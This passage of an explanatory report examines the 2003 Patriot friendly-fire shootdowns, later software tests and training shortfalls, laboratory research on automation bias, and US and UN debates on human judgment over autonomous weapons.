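The Army wrote a new version of Patriot's software, Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the faults found in Iraq. It also tested a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion command post, with more staff than the two people in a battery's van. The center would take over the decision to fire if the trial succeeded. According to Hawley, the Army was implicitly admitting that "two people inside a van" could no longer run engagements.

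The model resembled the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser, the kind of room in which the Vincennes crew had misreported correct data. A larger staff can compare Patriot's tracks with other sources, which both 2003 crews needed to do. But more people would be passing information by word of mouth, so the center would need the kind of double check that Vincennes lacked. It also had to work fast enough to stop a ballistic missile.

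The Army tested the software and the center between August 2006 and early 2007, and Hawley's team took part as evaluators. Crews completed the scheduled training but did not reach the required performance. The problems described in Hawley and colleagues' 2006 report on training, including unclear standards and poor feedback, came back. Mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent." Network links failed, and the system dropped or mismatched tracks.

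Hawley also saw staff rewrite test events to work around crews' weaknesses. That makes a test easier to complete but less informative about whether crews can supervise the system. He reports "enormous pressure" to support the software's release on the promise that someone would fix the problems later. The formal request for release mostly left out the problems with crew performance and training.

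The Army's procedures made it easier to fix equipment than training. When a test revealed a hardware fault, the program manager had to produce a plan to correct it, and the independent evaluator monitored progress. The evaluator judged that he had no authority to demand such a plan from the commands responsible for training. He could tell them about a problem, but they did not have to respond. Hawley saw one promising step in a demonstration of new training methods that used a simulator to build judgment through deliberate practice. The demonstration took place in the 5th Battalion of the 52nd Air Defense Artillery, Echo Battery's battalion in 2003.

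### What later tests found

The Pentagon's operational test office confirmed part of Hawley's account. Its assessment for fiscal year 2007, *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, found that Build 6 increased some operators' workload and required more expertise for some tasks than the Army's training standard provided. It also found a "marked improvement" since 2002 in Patriot's ability to work with other air defenses, although some issues remained. That finding was directly relevant to the isolation the Defense Science Board had described.

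The test could not show how crews would handle large numbers of friendly aircraft, which was the most important question about the 2003 shootdowns. The Army had only one simulator of the necessary kind, so it could test only one battery under load at a time, and the test office was still asking it to add a model of IFF. Since 2005 the office had also recommended that the Army test Patriot in joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft. Such exercises would help measure false alarms, because a test with few friendly jets gives crews few chances to mistake one for a missile.

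The Army had two simulators for the next software version, Build 6.5, so the battalion could see a combined picture from two batteries. The test office, DOT&E, still reported in 2010 that Patriot's complexity "has exceeded the current operator capabilities and training."

After the Build 7 test, DOT&E wrote in its report for fiscal year 2013 that training "remains inadequate" for complex engagements, as it had been in the two previous tests. The Army had worsened the problem by transferring many of the test unit's experienced operators to units about to deploy. With so many novices, the test couldn't show how an experienced crew would perform, but some of those novices might soon have had to operate the system in a war.

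That year the Pentagon also ended US participation in developing the Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS), after deciding not to field it. The Defense Science Board had expected Patriot to migrate to MEADS by about 2015, and thought MEADS's radars and links to other defenses would give crews a better view of the air battle. The Army had to keep improving Patriot instead.

Build 8 dealt more directly with the failures of 2003. It included changes to reduce false tracks, improve combat identification and support Mode 5, a newer encrypted IFF. In operational testing during 2017, the system hit all five of its flight-test targets. But DOT&E found that training did not prepare operators for complex engagements, making Build 8 the fourth software version in a row to receive that criticism or a similar one. The Army had still not carried out the recommended tests in crowded joint exercises,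 or the flight test against an anti-radiation missile target that it had planned for December 2007. The flight test would help check the Army's models of anti-radiation missiles, which the computer had mistaken the Tornado for.

A year later, DOT&E judged Build 8 to be at least as effective as Build 7. It also reported that the long-standing shortfalls in training continued and that Build 8 had introduced new problems in how soldiers and the system worked together. The details are in a classified report of April 2018, so the public findings cannot show whether the changes made a crew less likely to fire at a friendly aircraft.

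The tests do not settle the disagreement over operator control. Repeated failures in training fit Hawley's doubts about human supervision, but the Army never gave crews the preparation that the Defense Science Board's approach required. The tests show that poorly prepared crews supervise Patriot badly, but not how well expert crews could do it.

In 2017, Hawley credited the Army with accepting that "the system is not always right." The Army had added oversight to the chain of people who decide on an engagement, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But it had not made courses much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before becoming truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when crews faced unscripted events they had never practiced.

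## Experiments on how people supervise automated advice

The Pentagon tested Patriot's software, crews and training together, so a poor result could have come from any of them. In a laboratory, researchers can change one thing at a time, such as whether a computer gives advice, and count the mistakes. Much of the theory came before the experiments.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants. Bainbridge argued that engineers who distrust operators automate everything they can and leave operators the tasks that could not be automated. Operators then have to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, and she thought people were poorly suited to both. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice and an understanding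 of what the process is doing, which takes time to build. Operators who ran a plant by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes early to develop that understanding.

Bainbridge also doubted that anyone could check a fast computer as it worked. A computer can weigh more factors than a person, and do it faster, so the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If engineers installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, the supervisor has no better standard to judge it by. For failures that develop within seconds, she recommended a reliable automatic response, and thought nobody should build a plant where such a response was impossible and failure would be unacceptable. Her advice is hard to apply to air defense because a battery, unlike many plants, has no safe state. Holding fire protects friendly aircraft but exposes whatever the battery defends.

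In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined three terms that the field adopted. "Misuse" is relying on automation too much, and "disuse" is neglecting it, often because it raises false alarms. "Abuse" is automating functions without regard for how the people left in the system will perform. Hawley's "undisciplined automation" has the same definition as their "abuse", and Hawley described the Patriot crews' behavior as misuse. These terms separate designers' mistakes from operators' mistakes, but they don't explain why an operator relies on a machine too much, which could be because of exhaustion or obedience.

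### Students with an unreliable aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing the same simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives fuller figures. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and pressing a button when their aircraft passed points on a map. They had 100 events to handle over eight trials of about eight minutes each.

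For half of the students, an aid on the screen announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 percent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 percent. Skitka calls these misses omission errors. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and she calls these mistakes commission errors. Only one student with the aid followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23 percent followed all six.

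The published summary reports that the students without an aid outperformed the others. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but over the whole task the students with the aid did better, as the table shows. (Subtraction gives the unaided score on the wrong instructions. Those students had nothing to mislead them.)

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
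| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid added about 11 correct responses on ordinary events and led to about 6 fewer on the events where it failed. If the students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped raising their total score once it failed on about a fifth of events. But the scores weight all mistakes equally, and in air defense one wrong button press can kill a friendly crew.

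The students underrated the aid on average, so overrating it does not explain why they relied on it. They thought it announced about 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent, and they underrated its instructions by a similar margin. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, so knowing about a system's faults probably helps. Still, most students followed at least some instructions from an aid they thought was wrong nearly one time in five, which suggests that warning a crew about false tracks would not by itself make them check each track.

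### Why people accept a wrong answer

Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" because it obscures several different mechanisms, and warns that more training or new procedures will not address all of them. The experiments give good evidence for lapses of attention and for accepting a cue without checking it, weaker evidence for loss of skill, and little evidence for pressure from colleagues or commanders.

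The clearest evidence of lapses in attention comes from the six events that the computer in Skitka's experiment did not announce. Both groups faced them, but only the students who expected the computer to warn them missed many. Attention can also lapse without people looking away. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions, and then made the system fail. People who had lost track of the situation were slower to decide without it. They probably lost track because they had gone from actively working on a problem to passively receiving answers, and they lost track less when they had kept more control.

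This mechanism fits the 2003 Patriot shootdowns poorly, because both crews noticed the track. It better fits the long hours of boredom that Major General Vane mentioned when he requested the Patriot Vigilance study in response to the shootdowns.

Commission errors more closely resemble what happened in 2003. Skitka distinguished people who never look for other evidence from people who see it and discount it in favor of the computer. Two experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* added a third possibility, that people look at the contradictory reading without taking it in. Participants supervised a simulated industrial process with aids that automated different amounts of the work. The bias appeared with every aid, including those that left more of the task to the person.

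The remedy depends on which of these errors a crew makes. An alert to check the track helps operators who never look, but not those who look and trust the computer anyway. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did check, but only by querying the same broken transponder. Skitka's students had an independent, fully accurate source of evidence on the same screen, and neither Patriot crew did.

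Similar errors appear in military planning. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, tested a simple decision aid for officers supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can be redirected to new targets in flight. The test showed a potential for automation bias, and her analysis identified functions that the Navy should not automate. The aid was a rough prototype, so the test is better evidence that the bias can occur in such work than of how often it would.

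Skill loss is harder to study because a laboratory session lasts hours and skills fade over months or years. Bainbridge relied on studies in which experienced plant operators brought a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced operators overshot and corrected repeatedly. She inferred that a skilled operator who only monitors will eventually perform like a beginner. The process-control experiments found that people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most automated aid, but a short experiment can't show whether the cause was faded skill or a poor grasp of the current situation. Many Patriot soldiers had never learned to judge ambiguous tracks by hand, so they needed teaching rather than refresher practice.

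The evidence on social pressure is indirect. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds, and the correlation was 0.66 for errors on wrong instructions. She also cites earlier work in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes as people working alone. Both findings suggest that people try less hard when they share responsibility. But neither study involved an order from a superior, whereas White's case included an order to ready the launchers. The evidence that commanders discouraged doubt on Patriot comes from Hawley and the Army's inquiry, not from experiments.

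### When people ignore the machine

People also reject good advice. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a US Army report, treats neglect of automated aids as a common problem alongside over-reliance. In later experiments, some of the same researchers showed students slides of terrain and asked whether they contained a camouflaged soldier. The students at first considered their computer aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable.

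Operators often ignore an alerting system because it gives too many false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes this as the "cry-wolf effect". When real hazards are rare, as Iraqi missiles were in 2003, a system designed to miss none of them will give more false alarms for every real one. Its crew may then ignore the warning of a real missile.

Mistakes also affect trust more than successes do. In the second process-control experiment, an aid's failures changed how people used it more than a run of reliable performance did. Echo Battery's crew reportedly held fire on 15 apparent missiles the day after White's death, which fits that finding. Their distrust seems to have been right, but holding fire would have been dangerous if the missiles had been real.

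People who have good reason to doubt a computer can still overrule it too often. Suppose a system labels 100 tracks as friendly or hostile and gets 95 right. An operator doubts ten of the labels, three of them wrong and seven right. If she reverses all ten, she corrects three of the system's five mistakes but makes seven new ones, so accuracy falls from 95 to 91 percent. If the system got only 80 right, the same operator would doubt about 12 of its 20 wrong labels and 6 of its 80 right ones, and reversing them would raise accuracy to 86 percent.

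When a system chooses between two labels, overriding it improves accuracy only if more than half of the labels that crews doubt are wrong. Even when fewer than half are wrong, a commander may prefer that crews hold fire if a mistaken shot would do more harm than a missed threat. In 2003, Patriot crews had more reason to doubt an anti-radiation missile label than a ballistic missile label.

Adding a person can also make a good system worse. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which performance fell with computer help because operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses appeared where the AI alone had been better than the person. A Patriot commander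 can't use these averages to decide when to trust a particular alarm, but they are evidence against assuming that a person's veto always adds safety.

### Tests of possible remedies

Skitka's second experiment tested several remedies for automation bias on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Some received ordinary instructions, some were told that they must verify the computer's instructions, and some were taught about automation bias and how to avoid it. Half also saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction from the computer.

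Neither a second crew member nor the on-screen prompt made a significant difference. Students trained about the bias still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. Training about the bias did not reduce missed events. Students told that they must verify averaged 3.31, which was not significantly better than ordinary training.

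The result for pairs matters for air defense because armed forces often respond to a mistake by adding someone to the chain. The second student in each pair had to solve 75 multiplication problems while watching for errors, and only the first could press the buttons, so a dedicated checker with authority to act might do better. But the arrangement resembles Vincennes, where the senior air-defense officer beside Captain Rogers was too busy to compare a spoken report with his own console. The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit because it divided only 96 crews among many conditions.

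In a more recent trial, doctors trained in AI still scored lower when its advice contained errors. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored about 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85 percent for the other group. The trial did not include untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course helped.

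In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, experience gave radiologists some protection against wrong automated advice. The 27 participants classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 82 to 46 percent.

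In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft in a national security scenario and could use advice from a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with somewhat more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn measured participants' existing knowledge and did not assign them to training, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the pattern. If knowledge is the cause, a short familiarization course could make soldiers trust AI advice more than they would with no course.

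Showing the machine's reasoning has mixed effects. The Army Research Laboratory ran two experiments in which people supervised a convoy of three vehicles and decided whether to accept a software agent's suggested route changes. An explanation reduced complacency when people had little information of their own, but adding details that were hard to interpret encouraged it again. In the camouflage experiments, students who learned why the aid might err trusted it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

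An explanation also helps only if it contains something the supervisor can check independently. If Patriot had listed its reasons for classifying the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the crew would have seen a matching flight path and no IFF reply. Both observations were true, and they might have made the wrong label more convincing. A note that Iraq had few aircraft able to carry such a missile would have given the crew a reason to doubt the label.

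Findings on accountability differ between students and pilots. In a student experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, participants who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed accountability on airline pilots flying a simulator with computerized displays, and it had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't prove that feeling accountable makes pilots check more. The pilot study gives little support to the idea that punishing an officer after a mistake, as the Army's inquiry proposed in White's case, would make other crews more careful.

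When describing their decisions afterward, some of the same pilots also recalled cues that had not been present but that they would have expected to see if the automation had been right. This is a reason to be cautious about crews' testimony, including the altitudes that witnesses on Vincennes recalled. It also makes scenario fulfillment, the explanation offered for the false reports of a descent, somewhat more plausible, although misremembering an event is different from misperceiving it as it happens.

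### Comparing Patriot with Aegis

Laboratory studies usually examine one person or a small team, while the Patriot inquiries blamed the habits of a whole branch of the Army. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) co-written by Kahn, traces automation bias to the organization as well as to the user and the technical design, with a case study for each.

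CSET compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis to examine the role of organizations. The Army taught crews to trust the automation, while the Navy put more weight on the judgment of the ship's commander and his team. CSET concludes that organizations can use similar technology very differently, and that their doctrine, training and certification can create a bias toward the machine or guard against it.

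CSET's comparison supports Hawley's view that Patriot crews' trust was learned. It cannot show how much the Army's approach contributed to the shootdowns, because the services also differed in staffing, missions and the traffic they faced. It would be stronger with counts of how often each system misclassified friendly aircraft and how often its crew caught the mistake.

Vincennes was also an Aegis ship, and its disaster happened because the crew relied on what people said when the instruments were right. The Navy's emphasis on human judgment therefore carries its own risk. CSET's case study of Airbus and Boeing, which divide authority between pilots and computers differently, also found risks in both approaches, though different ones. It called for clear, consistent communication with users.

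### From the laboratory to a crew that fears being hit

Researchers have tried to reproduce time pressure in these experiments. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had participants match missiles to missions and changed the time limits toward the end. They expected people under pressure to rely on the automation more. Tighter deadlines can make people hurry, but the students in these experiments were not in danger if they ignored the computer, and they did not have to choose between their own lives and a stranger's.

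A frightened operator may check a track with unusual care or accept the first answer that seems to offer safety. Researchers do not yet understand well how risk affects people's responses to alarms. People who are unsure may act on an alarm because missing a real event is usually more dangerous than responding to a false one. If a real missile would kill the whole unit, firing when unsure is not necessarily a sign of bias.

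In other respects, the students' task seems to have been easier than a Patriot crew's. Skitka's automated aid failed on 12 events in 100, and the students knew that their gauges were perfect. Patriot made fewer errors per aircraft, which gave its crews less reason to check for them. The crews also had no gauge they could trust completely, so it was harder to be sure of what they found. But the students had only minutes of practice and little reason to care about the result. Because of these differences, nobody can use the students' error rates to predict those of a Patriot crew.

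The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. It appears among students, doctors, pilots and radiologists, so it probably occurs among military personnel too, though there is less direct evidence about them. The TADMUS display test that Morrison, Kelly and colleagues describe used eight expert Navy tactical officers, who were realistic subjects but too few to reveal uncommon errors. Another research team compared 236 West Point cadets with civilians of similar background, but this was a survey experiment, and the cadets did not yet hold command positions.

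Few of the studies resemble what happened on Vincennes, where Rogers accepted a colleague's spoken report while a console beside him displayed the correct altitude. In the experiments' terms, the colleague was the faulty aid and the computer was the accurate gauge. Experiments that offer both human and machine advice on the same task, such as Horowitz and Kahn's, come closer to his situation. An even closer test would make the two kinds of advice conflict and give an officer half a minute to decide which to check.

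## Rules on human judgment in weapons that fire automatically, 2012 to 2026

In November 2012, nine years after Lieutenant White's death, the Department of Defense issued its first policy on weapons that choose their own targets, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its central requirement, which the revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) kept, is that designers let the people who command and operate a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

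A Pentagon directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes operator-supervised weapons, such as Patriot in automatic mode, which a person can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, which roughly describes Patriot's other mode. Operator-supervised weapons have a person "on the loop" and semi-autonomous weapons have one "in the loop," though the directive uses neither phrase. A defense official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* claimed that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop." That is wrong if "in the loop" means that the weapon cannot fire until someone authorizes it.

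"Appropriate" is a deliberately loose word. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government explained that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the mission. People can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling each shot by hand. It added that an operator who approves a machine's recommendations by reflex exercises little judgment, even if she controls every step. Hawley had made much the same complaint about Patriot's semi-automatic mode.

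Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for not clarifying an ambiguous phrase when it revised the policy. The ambiguity is useful because one policy has to cover both a ship's gun with six seconds to react and a weapon whose operator has an hour. But the word "appropriate" is too vague to determine whether a particular crew complied, so the more specific duties are a better test.

### Duties that match Patriot's problems

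Several of those duties read like answers to what went wrong in 2003.

| Problem with Patriot | Duty in the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Crews did not learn that the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile | The services must train operators and commanders in the system's limitations and review that training periodically |
| Tests showed misclassified tracks, and upgrades did not fully fix them | The services must test realistically, retest after changes, and monitor for new conditions that call for more testing |
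| A tactical director apparently did not realize that readying the launchers would fire them | Displays must indicate which actions the operator performs and which the system performs |
| The missiles launched before he meant them to | The weapon must complete engagements within a time and area consistent with commanders' intentions, or else stop or ask an operator |

The requirement to show who does what is new. In 2012 the Pentagon required only that controls be "readily understandable to trained operators," give feedback on the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

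Neither text mentions Patriot, so the match is an inference from the wording. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) describes the 2023 version as the directive's first major update. Scharre led the group that drafted the original directive, and six years after it came out he discussed the Patriot shootdowns in his book *Army of None*. The book shows that he thought the shootdowns were important, but not that they shaped his draft.

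The testing duty calls for realistic conditions and enemies who adapt, but does not specify large numbers of friendly aircraft, which Patriot's testers had spent years requesting. A defensive weapon could perform well in tests against a clever enemy without meeting enough friendly jets to show how often it mistakes one for a target. The Pentagon defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but gives no number.

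### The exemption for defensive weapons

The Pentagon requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks." A time-critical attack leaves little time to respond, and a saturation attack sends more targets at once than people can handle one by one. Aegis and Patriot fit the exemption when they guard a ship or a base.

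In 2012 the exemption excluded weapons that select humans as targets. The 2023 version limits it to "materiel targets," meaning equipment. A piloted aircraft is equipment, so neither limit would have barred exempt weapons from targeting a jet like White's. The revision also extended the exemption to networked defenses located away from the base they protect and to defenses of deployed drones.

An exempt weapon must still meet the duties on testing, training and displays, but senior officials don't have to put it through their checklist. For other weapons, those officials must verify, among other things, that the design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to non-targets, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. The directive doesn't require senior officials to check either point for the weapons most like Patriot, because those weapons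 are exempt.

The exemption can reasonably be defended, because ships and batteries had used such defenses for decades and a second layer of approval could delay protection for people under attack. But the Army took Patriot, a familiar weapon, into a new setting, with a few enemy missiles among thousands of friendly flights. A substantial change in a weapon's environment or targets can trigger a new senior review if the weapon has already passed one, but if the weapon is exempt, the service that owns it has to notice the change.

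Outsiders cannot judge how much the senior review achieves. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous can also depend on orders or, on Patriot, on the setting of a switch. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons able to operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

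### The order to rewrite the directive

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, when *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on plans for a new command for autonomous weapons. The January 2023 text therefore appears to be the latest public version.

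Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the update would prevent friendly fire. He worried that a 90-day deadline and an instruction to remove barriers to rapid deployment would together weaken testing. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first, though he wanted Congress to write the human role into law. Patriot's history supports Gallego's worry more than Horowitz's confidence, because the Army kept fielding software after tests showed that crews were not ready for it.

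A Senate version of the annual defense bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. If "incidents" included false tracks on which crews held their fire, the reports could show how often this happens, a count that is missing for 2003.

On September 28, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, and they must reuse one another's test results. The memo does not change the rules for operating these weapons, but it directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay as well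 as the risk of use.

That is sensible when drones are attacking a base that has no defense. But it matters more for weapons that skip senior review, because the ordinary reviews are then the main check before fielding. The false missile tracks of 2003 also show the danger of reusing results from elsewhere. If interference between nearby radars caused them, as Theodore Postol suggested, testing one battery alone would not have revealed the fault.

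Monitoring rules also need people to carry them out. In October 2026 GAO reported on a survey of officials from ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. Officials from three projects did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring them after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). GAO was checking whether projects followed a 2021 memo on responsible AI, not Directive 3000.09, and it surveyed only ten of more than 300 projects.

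### "Meaningful human control" at the UN

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially harmful arms. Article 36, a British campaign group, had already proposed "meaningful human control" as the standard. In 2016 Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote for the group that this standard requires predictable, reliable technology and users who have accurate information about the weapon, the target and the surroundings. It also requires that people be able to judge and intervene in time, and that someone be accountable for the result.

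In September 2025, 42 states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement, according to The Cove. Australia did not join them. NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care." Britain uses both kinds of wording, with "appropriate human oversight" in one defense publication and "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" in its wider doctrine. It is therefore hard to tell a state's position from its choice of phrase without knowing what the state would require or forbid.

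The United States and Russia have argued that the existing law of war is sufficient and have opposed a binding treaty on these weapons. India has called a treaty premature. China has supported a ban, but only on weapons that meet a narrow definition. Its criteria include that nobody can stop the weapon after it starts. Patriot would fall outside that ban because its crew can intervene. Austria, Brazil and Mexico are among the states that want binding rules.

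The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, made a more specific proposal in 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and those that target people. It would limit the types of target, area, duration and situations of use for other autonomous weapons, and require human supervision that allows timely intervention. An air-defense battery could operate under these rules, but only within limits suited to the air traffic around it.

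Campaigners want binding law soon. Human Rights Watch published *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) during a week of UN talks in March 2026, in response to a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let its products be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. When the Pentagon rejected those terms, Human Rights Watch took this as a sign that the Pentagon would not uphold meaningful safeguards. The dispute is evidence of what the Pentagon wants to be free to do, but it reveals little about how the Pentagon supervises the defenses it already has.

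A growing number of states and organizations are asking for autonomous weapons to be regulated or banned (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In December 2024, 166 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution calling for further consultations, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed it. But the Geneva group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text there. Its mandate was to draw up elements of a possible instrument and report to the treaty's Review Conference in November 2026.

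Even a strong treaty might do little for pilots like White, because the law of war exists mainly to protect civilians, the wounded and prisoners, and does not forbid an army to shoot down its own aircraft by mistake. The shootdown of Flight 655, which killed civilians, is closer to the negotiators' concerns.

### Whether air defense has already lowered the standard

Bode and Watts argue that while diplomats debate how much human control to require, armed forces have been settling the question in practice. In their view, norms come from practice as well as treaties. When armed forces use a weapon in a certain way for years and few states object, that use comes to seem appropriate. The Pentagon's exemption fits this claim well, since it eased the rules for weapons such as Patriot and Aegis partly by describing what those weapons already did.

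Bode and Watts argue that automation has turned air-defense operators from controllers into supervisors who often cannot understand the system, grasp the situation or question a target in time. The 2003 Patriot shootdowns support this. The Vincennes shootdown supports it much less, because Captain Rogers decided to fire and the ship's computer had better information than he did. Bode and Watts also rely on accidents, which cannot show how well people supervise the many engagements that go right. But their claim has other support, because the Pentagon's testers found inadequate operator training in one Patriot software version after another.

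They infer from this that human control over individual shots has often become nominal. A person is present and may have to press a button, but adds little to the decision. That conclusion follows for a crew with only seconds to act and no independent evidence, but not for every crew.

The last step in the argument is that states have accepted this minimal human role, largely without debate, and that it now works against any stricter rule they might agree in Geneva. The evidence for this is mixed. After 2003, the Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire, and the Army added people and training. The services therefore did not consider minimal supervision good enough, but they kept automatic mode.

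"Lowered" also implies that the standard was once higher. On the night of July 11, 1943, Allied gunners at sea and ashore in Sicily shot down 23 American transport planes carrying paratroopers. People aimed and fired those guns, but fear and poor information left them little control over whom they killed. The problem predates automation, but automation gave supervisors a new way to be wrong, because they could accept a wrong label that the system presented as certain.

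### The case for speed

Defenders of these weapons reply that the weapons protect people who would otherwise die, and that nobody can approve every shot in a heavy attack. If 20 missiles arrive together and an operator has two minutes, at 15 seconds per approval she can approve only eight shots, leaving 12 missiles unengaged. If she can approve the defense as a whole, the computer can engage all 20, but she has judged the attack rather than each target.

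This is a good argument against always requiring approval for each shot. It is a weaker defense of how the Army used Patriot in 2003, when Iraq fired few missiles. Automatic fire still had a purpose, because even a single missile left a crew very little time. But crews rarely faced so many targets that they could not consider each one.

The speed of an engagement also does not explain why crews were poorly prepared. If people cannot judge each shot, they have to use their judgment earlier, in decisions about the classification criteria, the routes of friendly aircraft, and when to turn on automatic mode. Commanders had days or months to make those decisions. The Red Cross limits on area, duration and type of target apply at that stage, so a rule can require real control without requiring a person to judge each shot in seconds.

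### The F/A-18 under both standards

Hawley and Central Command disagree about whether the command post ordered the launch or only ordered the launchers to ready. The table applies the 2023 directive, which did not exist at the time, and the main elements of meaningful human control to both versions, because the result depends on which version is correct.

| Requirement | Standard | Hawley's version | Central Command's version |
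|---|---|---|---|
| A person could stop the weapon | Both | Yes | Yes |
| The weapon fired when the commander intended | Directive | No | Yes |
| The director understood what the system would do next | Both | No | Yes |
| The Army had trained crews to handle known false tracks | Both | No | No |
| The crew had time and separate evidence to question the track | Meaningful human control | No | No |

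The Pentagon could plausibly argue that Patriot's design met the directive's central sentence, because it gave operators a semi-automatic mode and a way to stop a shot. But the Army did not meet the supporting duties, because it had not prepared crews for a fault it already knew about. This is true of both versions. If Hawley is right, the weapon also fired before its commander meant it to.

Meaningful human control was absent in both versions. If someone ordered the launch, they did so with seconds left, relying on a false track confirmed by radars that may have shared the same error. If the Army's board was right that the director should have terminated the engagement after launch, he had control and failed to use it. But the power to abort is of little use without the time and training to recognize a false track.

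Alpha Battery, farther south, reportedly held its fire on the second F/A-18 because its officers had time to examine the flight data. If the soldiers' account is accurate, Patriot came closer to meaningful human control there than at another site the same night. A rule about the time and evidence available to a crew could account for that difference, while a rule that approves or bans Patriot as a type would not.

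## Mistaken shootdowns by air defenses, 2020 to 2026

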